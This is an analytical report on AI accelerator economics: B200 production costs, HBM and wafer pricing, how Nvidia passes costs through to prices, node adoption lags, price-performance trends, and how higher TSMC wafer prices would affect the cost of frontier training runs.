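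The best number of chiplets depends heavily on yield. Graening and colleagues found that the cheapest way to build an 800 mm² design was with nine dies of 88 mm² on a 3 nm process, and with four dies of 200 mm² at 40 nm. But they assumed 0.5 defects per square centimetre, over five times the figure given for N7 in *Wafer-scale Computing*. With fewer defects, the cheapest design would use larger chiplets.

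Packaging offsets part of the saving from chiplets. Feng and Ma estimated that AMD's use of chiplets in processors on 7 and 12 nm cut die costs by up to 50%, but packaging made up 30% of the cost of the 16-core version. For an 800 mm² design on 5 nm, going from three chiplets to five reduced the cost of defects by less than another 10%. Each additional chiplet design also needs its own reticles and engineering work. Feng and Ma calculated that splitting a 5 nm design of this size into two chiplets would pay off only after sales of about two million units.

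## From die to accelerator: how much of an AI chip's price is the wafer

Nvidia's B200, an accelerator released in 2024, costs about $6,400 to make and sells for $30,000 to $40,000. Its two logic dies account for about $900 of that cost, or less than 3% of the price. If TSMC made the same dies on $45,000 wafers, each accelerator would cost about $1,800 more to make. The price could then rise by 5% to 28%, depending on how Nvidia sets its margin.

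### What a B200 costs to make

Epoch AI estimated the B200's cost by adding up the costs of its parts. Few of the inputs are public, so it used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain input from a plausible range and calculates the total. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the estimate is.

The B200 has 192 gigabytes (GB) of HBM3E, the generation of memory before HBM4. Epoch AI prices HBM3E at $14 to $17 per GB. To calculate the packaging cost per accelerator, it estimates how much of TSMC's advanced packaging revenue comes from CoWoS and how much of that Nvidia pays, then divides Nvidia's payment by an estimated 4.5 to 5 million accelerators of the B200's generation, Blackwell.

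Some packages fail, and TSMC cannot recover the dies and memory inside them. Epoch AI puts the packaging yield between 65% and 95%:

cost per good accelerator = (logic dies + HBM) ÷ packaging yield + packaging + other parts

The packaging charge stays outside the division because Epoch AI has already spread Nvidia's whole packaging bill over the good packages. The table shows the results from Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, with "other parts" as the remainder:

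| Part | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | $2,900 | 45% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Dies and HBM lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 16% |
| Logic dies | $900 | 14% |
| Other parts, such as the circuit board and power delivery | $500 | 8% |

The packaging losses are the least certain item, ranging from $420 to $1,700. Blackwell's packaging yield was low early in production and has improved since, so a recent B200 probably costs less than $6,400 to make. Before production began, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James estimated a similar total of about $6,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says Blackwell GPU to cost $30,000*.

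Epoch AI's estimate excludes research, software, networking and data-centre equipment. At the reported selling prices, it implies a gross margin of around 80% on the chip itself, compared with about 73% for Nvidia as a whole. Nvidia earns most of its Blackwell revenue from boards, servers and racks, and Epoch AI thinks the other components in them carry lower margins.

### Memory's growing share

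The B200 is typical of the industry. Epoch AI applied the same kind of calculation to the accelerators that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design:

| Component | Share of spending, first quarter of 2024 | Share of spending, fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 13% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

Total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase, mainly because each accelerator carried more memory. Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB, the B200 has 192 GB and the B300, a later Blackwell model, has 288 GB. The estimates could be wrong by several percentage points, but even if every component's cost were at the extreme that shifts logic's share the most, logic would have made up only 9 to 19% of spending at the end of 2025.

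In 2026 the price of conventional memory rose much faster than the price of HBM. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) projected that contract prices for conventional memory chips would rise by 58 to 63% in the second quarter alone. Suppliers sell HBM mainly under annual contracts, and TrendForce (2025) had reported a 2026 increase of about 20% for HBM3E.

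This left HBM less profitable than standard server memory. According to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026), a wafer of HBM brought in less revenue than a wafer of standard server memory from the first quarter of 2026. Suppliers could therefore threaten to make less HBM unless customers paid more for it in 2027.

Forecasts of the 2027 increase in HBM prices vary widely. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026) reports predictions of more than 50% from analysts and about 79% from the bank UBS. Industry sources cited in Han's *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (2026) thought prices could more than double, partly because HBM4 costs more to make. 快科技's *三星HBM4报价超前代3倍* (2026) reports the highest forecast, from TrendForce, of a 121% rise in the average price. Part of that rise reflects a shift towards the more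 expensive HBM4, so the price of a given type of memory should rise less.

快科技 also reported that Samsung was asking $4 per gigabit ($32 per GB) for HBM4, compared with about $1.50 per gigabit ($12 per GB) for HBM3E. 박 (2026), in *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*, reported that the investment bank Cantor heard similar prices for SK Hynix's HBM4 at a trade show: $32 per GB for Nvidia, $36 for Broadcom and $40 for AMD. Samsung's price was still under negotiation, but the two reports support each other. The HBM3E price is below Epoch AI's range, so the memory in a B200 may cost somewhat less than $2,900.

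### The B200 on a $45,000 wafer

The effect of a higher wafer price is easiest to see if nothing else about the B200 changes. The table keeps the two 800 mm² dies and the 60% die yield, and sets the packaging yield at 80%, the middle of Epoch AI's range:

| Wafer price | Cost of two good dies | Production cost | Increase in production cost | Increase as a share of a $35,000 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
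| $17,000 | $890 | $6,400 | | |
| $38,000 | $1,980 | $7,800 | 21% | 4% |
| $45,000 | $2,340 | $8,200 | 28% | 5% |
| $55,000 | $2,860 | $8,900 | 39% | 7% |

At $45,000 per wafer, the two dies cost $1,460 more, but the production cost rises by about $1,800 because Nvidia also has to replace the dies lost in failed packages (1,460 ÷ 0.8). If only 49% of the dies worked, as at 0.10 defects per square centimetre, a $45,000 wafer would cost Nvidia as much per accelerator as a $55,000 wafer at the normal yield.

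At $32 per GB, the B200's 192 GB of HBM would cost about $6,100 instead of $2,900. After packaging losses, this would add about $4,100 to the B200's production cost, more than twice what the $45,000 wafer would add.

More expensive memory also makes the wafer a smaller part of the total. On the same assumptions, an accelerator with the B200's dies on $17,000 wafers, but with 288 GB of memory at $32 per GB, would cost about $14,200 to make. Moving to $45,000 wafers would raise its cost by 13%, not 28%.

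Keeping the die area fixed makes A14 look worse than it is. Judging by the nodes' maximum densities, an A14 die could hold about 2.5 times as many transistors as an N5 die of the same size, so the accelerator would be much more capable.

### How much of a cost increase Nvidia passes on

If Nvidia kept its dollar profit per accelerator the same, a production cost increase of $1,800 would raise a $35,000 price by 5%, to $36,800. If it kept its percentage gross margin the same, the price would rise by 28%, in line with the production cost, to about $45,000. In that case each extra dollar of cost would add about $5.50 to the price, because the price is about 5.5 times the cost.

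The logic die accounts for little of the past rise in accelerator prices. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, Nvidia's flagship accelerator cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100). The H100's die costs about $420, so the higher cost of logic silicon can explain at most 1.5% of the $28,300 increase. Buyers were paying for far more computing power, and in 2023 scarce supply also raised prices.

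The step from the H100 to the B200 is harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's partners sold the H100 for $30,000 to $40,000 when demand peaked, and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave the same range for Blackwell. The Raymond James analyst estimated the production cost at $3,100 for the H100 and $6,000 for the B200. On these figures, Nvidia did not pass the increase on to buyers.

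However, the partners' price included their own profit. *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* (Patel, Xie and Tseng, 2024) puts Nvidia's gross margin on the H100 above 85%. At a production cost of $3,100, a margin of exactly 85% would mean a price of only about $20,700. Nvidia may therefore have charged considerably more for the B200 than for the H100, but the B200 is a much better product, so the difference doesn't show how Nvidia responds to costs.

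The memory shortage of 2026 is a better test, because it raised the cost of products Nvidia was already selling. Nvidia reported gross margins of 75.0% for the quarter ending in July 2026 and 74.8% for the next quarter. In August, its managers told analysts that memory prices would lower the margin to 71–72% in the quarter ending in January 2027. They expected it to recover to 72–73% in the following fiscal year as price increases took effect and new products sold in volume, according to 钛媒体's *英伟达：伴随产品涨价落地与新一代高毛利产品放量，2028财年毛利率将修复至72%-73%*. The forecast for the January quarter was unchanged in November, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

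TrendForce relayed a Bloomberg report that Nvidia planned to raise prices by more than 15% in early 2027 for servers with Blackwell accelerators and the next generation, Rubin. In *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, Shilov (2026) also linked Nvidia's new pricing for the coming fiscal year to rising costs.

These numbers give a rough measure of pass-through. Suppose a server costs $25 to make and sells for $100, a margin of 75%. If the price rises to $115 and the margin falls to 72.5%, that implies a cost of about $31.60. The cost has risen by $6.60 and the price by $15, so the price has risen about $2.30 for each extra dollar of cost. It would have risen $1 per extra dollar if the seller had kept the same dollar margin, and $4 if it had kept the same percentage margin.

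| Rule | Extra price per extra dollar of cost | Price of a $35,000 accelerator on $45,000 wafers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dollar margin | $1.00 | $36,800 | 5% |
| Rate implied by Nvidia's plans for 2027 | $2.30 | $39,100 | 12% |
| Fixed percentage margin | $5.50 | $45,000 | 28% |

The middle row is the best guess, but a rough one, because it applies a company-wide margin to server prices and Nvidia's product mix will change in 2027. A price increase well above 15% would also bring the ratio closer to a fixed percentage margin. Fubon Research, which TrendForce cites, thinks Nvidia could keep a margin of 75 to 80% by charging more for its systems, even if HBM4 cost nearly twice as much as HBM3E. But Nvidia's own forecast implies that it will absorb part of the cost.

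Nvidia might find a wafer price increase as easy to pass on as the memory increase. AMD, Google and Amazon all buy their logic dies from TSMC, so their costs would rise at the same time and Nvidia would risk losing fewer sales by raising its prices. The shortage of accelerators matters at least as much, because while customers want more than Nvidia can supply, it can raise prices whether or not its costs have changed. A buyer can't easily tell how much of the increase came from TSMC.

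### In-house accelerators

Google pays Broadcom for its TPUs, and Broadcom has TSMC make them. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* counts this payment as the TPU's price because Google had no outside customers for the chips before 2026. Epoch AI expected Broadcom's TPU revenue to be about $5.5 billion in one quarter of 2026 and estimated shipments of 441,000 chips in a slightly earlier quarter. That suggests a price of roughly $12,000 per chip, about a third of what a B200 costs.

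A cheaper chip is more exposed to the wafer price. If a $12,000 TPU used as much logic silicon as a B200, an extra $1,800 in wafer costs would raise its price by 15%, even if Broadcom passed on the increase without a markup. The same increase would add 5% to the price of a B200. If the TPU also cost $6,400 to make and Broadcom kept its percentage margin, the TPU's price would rise by $3,400, or 28%.

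Google would still pay less in dollars than an Nvidia customer. The B200's price would rise by about $4,100 at the rate implied by Nvidia's plans, or by $10,000 if Nvidia kept its percentage margin fixed. More expensive wafers would therefore not shrink the price advantage of in-house chips in dollars, unless Nvidia absorbed most of the increase.

This advantage belongs to the company that owns the design. From 2026 Google also sells TPUs to customers such as Anthropic, who pay whatever margin Google adds. In-house designers may also pay more for memory. Broadcom pays SK Hynix 12% more per GB than Nvidia does, according to Cantor's figures.

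### Other chips that use advanced wafers

An accelerator contains TSMC silicon beyond its main logic dies. The bottom die of an HBM4 stack can be made on N3. A stack covers about 11 by 11 millimetres, according to Epoch AI. At 0.07 defects per square centimetre, a $26,000 wafer would yield roughly 480 good dies of that size. Each would cost about $54, or $430 for an accelerator with eight stacks, which is about 5% of the price of the memory at $32 per GB. On a $45,000 wafer, the eight dies would cost about $750.

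Servers also need processors and network chips, many of them made on advanced nodes. Nvidia's GB200 board, for example, has one processor for every two B200s. If these chips added 400 mm² of advanced silicon per accelerator, that silicon would cost about $160 at $17,000 per wafer and $410 at $45,000 per wafer.

The two items together would raise the extra cost from $1,800 to about $2,400 per accelerator, or 7% of a $35,000 price. This assumes everything moves to the most expensive process, which is unlikely because memory makers can use N12 for the bottom die, and chips that mainly drive external connections gain little from a new node.

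TSMC could also charge more for packaging. Packaging and logic dies together make up about $2,000 of the B200's production cost. A 10% increase in the packaging charge would add $110 to that cost, about as much as a 10% increase in the price of a $17,000 wafer would.

### Design costs and the $725 million figure

Designing an accelerator can cost more per unit than making its logic dies. Tom's Hardware reported that Huang put Nvidia's spending on its modern GPU architectures and designs at over $10 billion. Spread over 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell accelerators, this comes to at least $2,000 each, more than twice the $900 for the dies. The amount per unit falls as Nvidia sells more accelerators, and some of the design work will carry over to later generations.

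Like TSMC's research spending, this comes out of gross profit. Nvidia's operating expenses totalled about 8% of revenue in the quarter to October 2026, according to its accounts. An 80% gross margin on a chip therefore slightly overstates what Nvidia finally earns from it.

The best-known figure for 2 nm design is $725 million, from the Commercial Times article that also gave the $45,000 wafer price. Tom's Hardware read it as the cost of developing one 2 nm chip. If that is right, it is about a fourteenth of what Nvidia spent on a whole generation of several chips.

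Even on that reading, the $725 million figure is hard to use, because neither Tom's Hardware nor TechNode explains whether it includes software, licences for existing circuit designs or failed attempts. A company that reuses most of an earlier chip would spend less, and one that designs a large accelerator from scratch might spend much more. The figure is better treated as a rough cost for a major project than as the minimum cost of designing an N2 chip.

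Its effect depends almost entirely on sales:

| Accelerators sold | Design cost per accelerator at $725 million |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | $14,500 |
| 500,000 | $1,450 |
| 3.2 million | $230 |

The last row represents a year of Google TPU shipments at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. For Google, design is a minor cost next to an extra $1,800 for wafers. A start-up that sells 50,000 accelerators would pay eight times as much per unit for design as for the more expensive wafers. High design costs are therefore more likely than wafer prices to keep small companies off the newest nodes. All the companies that TechNode listed as having booked N2 capacity are large, among them Apple, AMD, Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

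### From a new node to a training cluster

Accelerators usually reach a new node well after phone chips do. The table compares the year TSMC began volume production on a node with the year a large accelerator used it:

| Accelerator | Node | Node in volume production | Accelerator available | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | N7 | 2018 | 2020 | 2 years |
| Nvidia H100 | N5 family | 2020 | 2022 | 2 years |
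| Nvidia B200 | N5 family | 2020 | 2024 | 4 years |
| AMD MI350 | N3 | 2022 | 2025 | 3 years |
| Amazon Trainium3 | N3 | 2022 | around the start of 2026 | 3 years |
| Nvidia Rubin | N3 | 2022 | 2026 | 4 years |
| AMD MI450 | N2 | late 2025 | second half of 2026 (planned) | about 1 year |
| Nvidia Feynman | A16 (reported) | around the end of 2026, or 2027 | 2028 (planned) | 1 to 2 years |

The long gap before Rubin was partly an accident. Patel and colleagues wrote that Blackwell was the first generation for which Nvidia did not move its data-centre GPUs to a new node, and blamed problems with TSMC's first version of N3. Nvidia doubled the amount of silicon per accelerator instead. This shows that a designer can skip a new node for a generation if it is too expensive or not good enough, but will then need larger packages and more wafers.

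AMD, by contrast, plans to put its MI450 accelerator on N2 within about a year of the process entering volume production, sooner than any of the earlier chips in the table. AMD's accelerators combine several smaller dies, or chiplets, which are less affected by the defects of a young process. Other designers may also be able to move to new processes sooner as they adopt chiplets.

The only evidence so far of demand for A14 accelerators is C.C. Wei's remark that AI customers are interested, and no accelerator has been named. If the first A14 accelerators came one to two years after volume production in 2028, they would arrive in 2029 or 2030. The A12 version, which suits large AI chips better, would follow in 2030 or 2031. If A14 took as long as N3 to reach Nvidia's accelerators, it would not do so until 2032.

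Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes a logic wafer about ten weeks before the designer sells the accelerator. Buyers then have to install tens of thousands of accelerators and run them for months to train a model, so a frontier model trained on accelerators that become available in 2029 might not be ready until 2030.

Developers will keep using older accelerators alongside new ones. According to Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, the last frontier model trained on a leading chip is published a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. By that measure, developers could still be training frontier models in 2030 on Rubin accelerators bought in 2026. The price of A14 wafers will therefore have almost no effect on training before 2030. Until then, the prices of memory and of N3, N2 and A16 wafers matter more.

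## From accelerator to training run: the price of computation

A training run of 10²⁷ operations on Nvidia's B200 costs roughly $300 million, of which about $4 million pays for TSMC's wafers. If those wafers cost $45,000 each instead of $17,000, the run would cost 2 to 13% more, depending on how Nvidia sets its prices. Accelerators have recently improved fast enough to offset even a 13% increase within about six months. An A14 wafer also holds so many more transistors that a new design would avoid most of the increase.

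### Performance per dollar since 2023

Epoch AI estimates that between early 2023 and the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went on the H100, and then by roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Blackwell accelerators.

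Price-performance has also improved over a longer period of rising wafer prices. In constant dollars, the GB300, a Blackwell accelerator from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, but it has roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times as much per dollar. Over the same period, the price of the wafers Nvidia used rose nearly fourfold, from around $4,600 at 16 nm to $17,000 for the N5 family.

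Epoch AI's measure depends on how it counts performance. Accelerators can calculate with numbers of different lengths, in formats such as FP32, FP16, FP8 and FP4, which use 32, 16, 8 and 4 bits. Halving the length usually doubles the speed. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits, so a chip gets no credit for doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long. It then adds up all the chips sold in a quarter:

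price-performance = total bit-operations per second ÷ total spending

The chips that sell most therefore count most. The table shows how five of them compared in the fourth quarter of 2025:

| Accelerator | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Spending in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.00 | $0.6 billion |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | $15.5 billion |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | $32.0 billion |
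| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | $1.3 billion |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | $1.6 billion |

The Amazon and Google chips look so cheap partly because Epoch AI counts them at cost to those companies, without a margin like Nvidia's.

The 49% rate depends on the period and the number format. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40% a year. Much of the GB300's lead over the GB200 comes from FP4. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) lists the GB300 at 14,000 trillion operations per second in FP4 but only 4,500 trillion in FP8. Rated by its FP8 speed, the GB300 would score about 1.5, less than the GB200, and growth between the first and last quarters would fall from 40% to 30% a year. A developer that trains in FP8 has seen a rate closer to 30%.

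### Why other measures give lower rates

Epoch AI previously estimated, using a different method, that price-performance grew 37% a year. It took the price of an eight-GPU server when each leading GPU came out, divided it by eight and adjusted it for inflation. Each GPU model counted equally, however many Nvidia sold, and its price included a share of the rest of the server. The change from 37% to 49% is therefore weak evidence that progress has sped up. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives an even earlier estimate.

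Del Sozzo and colleagues kept to one number format at a time. They fitted exponential trends to Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025, using launch prices without adjusting for inflation:

| Measure, per dollar | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 41% |
| FP32 speed | 31% |
| Memory capacity | 9% |
| Memory bandwidth | 8% |

Even the FP16 series includes a one-off gain from shorter numbers, because Nvidia's GPUs had no FP16 circuits before 2016 and Del Sozzo and colleagues used FP32 speeds for the older ones. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses FP32 throughout. This makes old and new chips easier to compare, but leaves out the faster formats that developers now train with.

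### Where the gain from H100 to B200 came from

In a 2024 presentation, Nvidia's chief scientist gave the peak low-precision speed of the H100 as 4,000 trillion operations per second and that of the B200 as 20,000 trillion. Both figures in Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, appear to include a doubling from sparsity, a technique that skips zeros in the data, so the fivefold ratio is fair. It divides into three factors:

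| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter numbers (FP4 instead of FP8) | 2.0 |
| More silicon (two dies of about 800 mm² instead of one of 814 mm²) | 2.0 |
| Everything else, mainly more transistors per square millimetre | 1.3 |

The number of transistors per square millimetre rose by about a third, from 98 million to 130 million, which is enough to explain the last factor. Both chips belong to the N5 family, so the increase came from refinements to the process and the design, not from a new node. Memory doesn't appear in the table because it has no effect on peak speed, though the B200's larger memory helps it get closer to its peak in practice.

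Measured in Epoch AI's bit-operations, which cancel out the switch to FP4, performance rose 2.5-fold. Performance per dollar rose by 76%, so the price must have risen by about 40%, from $26,000 for an H100 in 2025 to around $37,000 for an accelerator with twice the silicon.

The next generation, Rubin, did move to a new node, TSMC's N3P, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. Kyle Aubrey, who directs technical marketing at Nvidia, compares it with Blackwell:

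| | Blackwell | Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Transistors | 208 billion | 336 billion | 1.6 |
| Ordinary FP32 speed (trillion operations per second) | 80 | 130 | 1.6 |
| FP4 training speed (trillion operations per second) | 10,000 | 35,000 | 3.5 |

Ordinary arithmetic sped up exactly in proportion to the transistor count. The remaining factor of 2.2 applies only to low-precision matrix arithmetic, where Nvidia redesigned the circuits. NVIDIA (2026) also advertises that Rubin can train mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each input, with a quarter as many GPUs.

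Comparing Rubin with the B200 is a good way to test how much a more expensive wafer matters. If Rubin's dies are the same size as the B200's and have the same yield, they would cost about $1,350 on $26,000 wafers, compared with $890 on $17,000 wafers. The silicon cost per unit of FP32 speed would then be only 6% lower, because the higher wafer price offsets nearly all the benefit of the new process. The cost per unit of FP4 speed would be 56% lower.

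### Which gains can continue

Dally also divided up Nvidia's progress over 12 years, from the K20X of 2012 to the B200. Since the factors multiply, the shares below are logarithmic:

| Source | Factor | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 32 | 41% |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 3 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 8% |
| Larger dies | 2 | 8% |

The threefold gain attributed to the process probably understates TSMC's contribution. Density rose about elevenfold between 28 nm and N5, and Nvidia needed many of the extra transistors to build the circuits behind the complex instructions. Still, *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) also concludes that better processes alone can't meet the demand for AI computing, and points to packaging, specialised matrix circuits and number formats as well.

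The gains from using shorter numbers are the most likely to run out. Nvidia has gone from 32 bits per number to 4, so only two more halvings are possible before reaching a single bit. Each halving also reduces accuracy. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that these gains could continue.

More complex instructions can offer little further gain in efficiency. According to Dally, fetching and decoding an instruction takes about 30 picojoules of energy, whatever the instruction does. A simple multiply-and-add uses only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead takes twenty times as much energy as the arithmetic. An instruction that multiplies whole blocks of numbers reduces the overhead to between 16 and 22%. Removing the remaining overhead would improve efficiency by no more than about a fifth.

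Designers can keep adding silicon as packages grow, but each addition also requires more memory, packaging and power. Memory has improved slowly per dollar, and HBM prices are now rising. If computing speed keeps growing faster than bandwidth, accelerators will spend more time waiting for data, and increases in peak speed will help less.

The process should keep improving, but slowly. A14's gains in density and speed over N2 would together make a die of the same size 32 to 38% faster if the package could supply the extra power. That is 10 to 14% a year over two and a half to three years, no faster than wafer prices have been rising.

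Dally expects another tenfold gain in efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement combined. Rubin shows that redesigned circuits can still produce large improvements. But Epoch AI found that raw speed had grown by only about 20% a year, excluding gains from shorter numbers and specialised matrix circuits. For the years around 2030, growth in price-performance of 20 to 30% a year seems a safer assumption than 49%.

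### How to estimate the cost of a run

The cost of a training run follows from the accelerator time it needs:

accelerator time = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation)

cost of the run = accelerator time × (installed price ÷ useful life) + energy

The installed price includes each accelerator's share of the server and network. Dividing this price by the accelerator's useful life gives a cost per unit of time, so the cost of a training run covers only the time it occupies the hardware.

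This approach comes from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. They selected 41 models that had ranked among the ten with the most training compute when they came out, and estimated the cost of each in four steps:

1. They looked up the earliest known price of the accelerator, or estimated the production cost if it was a Google TPU.
2. They multiplied that price by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover the network between servers.
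3. They charged the run for the value the hardware lost while training, assuming that it lost about 28% of its value each year as better chips arrived.
4. They added electricity, based on the hardware's rated power, its average use of that power, the data centre's overhead and industrial electricity prices.

On average, accelerators made up 44% of the cost, the rest of the server 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%. Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of staff and experiments for four models. Staff pay, including equity, made up 29 to 49% of total development cost, computing hardware 47 to 64%, and energy 2 to 6%.

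Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train when hardware is charged by time, although the hardware cost $800 million to buy. Their estimates for individual models could be wrong by a factor of three or four. For Meta's OPT-175B, they estimated $0.7 million, compared with nearly $2 million based on the developers' logbook. Renting the hardware from cloud companies would have cost about twice their estimates on average, but costs grew at a similar rate on both measures.

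That rate was 2.4 times a year from 2016. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a higher rate of 3.5 times a year, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives a range of 2 to 3.5. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, the cost would reach about $1.1 billion by the end of 2026 if it grew 2.4 times a year, or about $4.7 billion if it grew 3.5 times a year. These figures are extrapolations, not estimates for any actual model.

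### A run of 10²⁷ operations

The following example uses the B200, whose production cost and price are better known than Rubin's:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | FP8, without sparsity |
| Utilisation | 40% | Assumption; the 2022 model BLOOM reached 48% |
| Accelerator price | $35,000 | Middle of the reported range |
| Installed price | $70,600 | Cottier and colleagues' factors of 1.64 and 1.23 |
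| Useful life | 4 years | Assumption |
| Power | 1.8 kilowatts per accelerator, including its share of the server | Assumption |
| Average use of that power | 75% | Cottier and colleagues |
| Data-centre overhead | 10% | Cottier and colleagues |
| Electricity | 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour | Assumption |

Each accelerator performs 2 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, so the run takes 5 × 10¹¹ accelerator-seconds, or about 139 million hours. A cluster of 100,000 B200s would finish in 58 days. Buying that cluster would cost $7.1 billion, but the run uses only a small part of its life:

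| Component | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | $139 million | 47% |
| Rest of the servers | $89 million | 30% |
| Network | $52 million | 18% |
| Energy | $17 million | 6% |
| Total | $296 million | |

The shares are close to those Cottier and colleagues found, mostly because the example uses their factors. Those factors come from older servers, and Cottier and colleagues thought the server factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.1. Like their estimates, the total excludes the cost of the data-centre building.

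Several other assumptions matter as much. At 30% utilisation, the run would cost $395 million. In FP16, which runs at half the speed, it would cost $593 million. Using Cottier and colleagues' 28% annual loss of value instead of a four-year life would raise the total to about $377 million. They also estimated that a developer's experiments and failed attempts bring total compute to 2.2 times that of the final run, which would raise the cost to about $650 million, excluding staff.

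The run uses up the equivalent of about 4,000 accelerators' working lives. Making that many accelerators takes about 260 wafers, including the silicon lost in faulty dies and failed packages. At $17,000 each, the wafers cost $4.4 million, or 1.5% of the total cost.

### The same run with more expensive wafers

The table applies the low, middle and high A14 prices to the B200's dies and assumes the new process brings no improvement. Its columns follow the three pricing rules described for Nvidia.

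| Wafer price | Same dollar profit | $2.30 per extra dollar of cost | Same percentage margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $38,000 | +$5 million (2%) | +$12 million (4%) | +$30 million (10%) |
| $45,000 | +$7 million (2%) | +$17 million (6%) | +$40 million (13%) |
| $55,000 | +$10 million (3%) | +$23 million (8%) | +$54 million (18%) |

At $45,000, the wafer price is 165% higher and the training run costs 2 to 13% more. The middle column is again the best guess.

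In these results, only the accelerator's price changes. If the companies that supply servers and networks also raised their prices in proportion, the largest increase for a $45,000 wafer would be 27%. That is an upper limit, since most of their costs would not have changed. On $12,000 in-house chips with as much silicon as a B200, a run would cost 6 or 7% more even if nobody charged a markup on the increase.

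Other changes can have effects of this size. HBM at $32 per gigabyte would add about $16 million to the cost of the run if Nvidia kept its dollar profit the same. If utilisation fell from 40% to 35%, the cost would rise by 14%, slightly more than the higher wafer price would add if Nvidia kept its percentage margin. A 13% cost increase sets developers back about four months if price-performance grows at 49% a year, or about six months if it grows at 30%.

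### What A14's density and power savings are worth

No designer would put an unchanged B200 on A14. Rubin's two dies hold 1.6 times as many transistors as the B200's. The move from N3 to N2 raises the maximum density by another 23%, and A14 raises it by a further 20%. Together, these gains would let an A14 die hold about 2.4 times as many transistors as a B200 die of the same size.

A chip with the B200's 208 billion transistors would then need only about 670 mm² of silicon, little enough for a single die. The table shows what that die would cost at the same defect density as before, and how the cost of the 10²⁷-operation run would change if everything else about the accelerator stayed the same:

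| Wafer | Logic silicon per accelerator | Run cost, same dollar profit | Run cost, same percentage margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 family, $17,000 | $890 | | |
| A14, $38,000 | $730 | −0.3% | −1.4% |
| A14, $45,000 | $870 | no change | −0.2% |
| A14, $55,000 | $1,060 | +0.3% | +1.6% |

At $45,000 a wafer, A14's extra density offsets the whole increase in the wafer price. If A14 began with 0.10 defects per square centimetre instead of 0.07, the die would cost about $1,030 and the run would cost up to 1.3% more. The comparison assumes that speed depends on the number of transistors, as the speed of ordinary arithmetic did between Blackwell and Rubin, and leaves out any gain from A14 running faster.

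A14 also uses 25 to 30% less power than N2 at the same speed, and the saving over the N5 family should be larger. If the logic dies draw 1,000 of the 1,800 watts per accelerator, even the saving over N2 would cut the run's electricity bill by $2.3 million to $2.8 million, or just under 1% of the total cost. Energy is a small part of the total partly because chips have become more efficient. Rahman found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the energy efficiency of leading accelerators had doubled about every two years.

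Higher wafer prices mainly deprive AI developers of a saving they would once have received. Before 28 nm, each new process usually cut the cost of a transistor by 30%. Three more such cuts, for N3, N2 and A14, would have brought the B200's logic silicon down to about $300 instead of $870. The training run would then have cost 1% less if Nvidia kept the same profit in dollars, or 5% less if it kept the same percentage margin.

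## Wafer supply, spending and the growth of training compute

If training compute grows fivefold a year, a 13% rise in the cost of a run sets a developer back by about four weeks. A wafer shortage could do more harm, because developers can't buy accelerators that haven't been made, however much they spend. TSMC is spending record amounts on new factories, but it expects demand to exceed supply in 2027 and already chooses which customers to serve first.

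### What a training budget buys

The compute a developer can afford for one training run depends on four things:

training compute = hardware spending × performance per dollar × utilisation × run length

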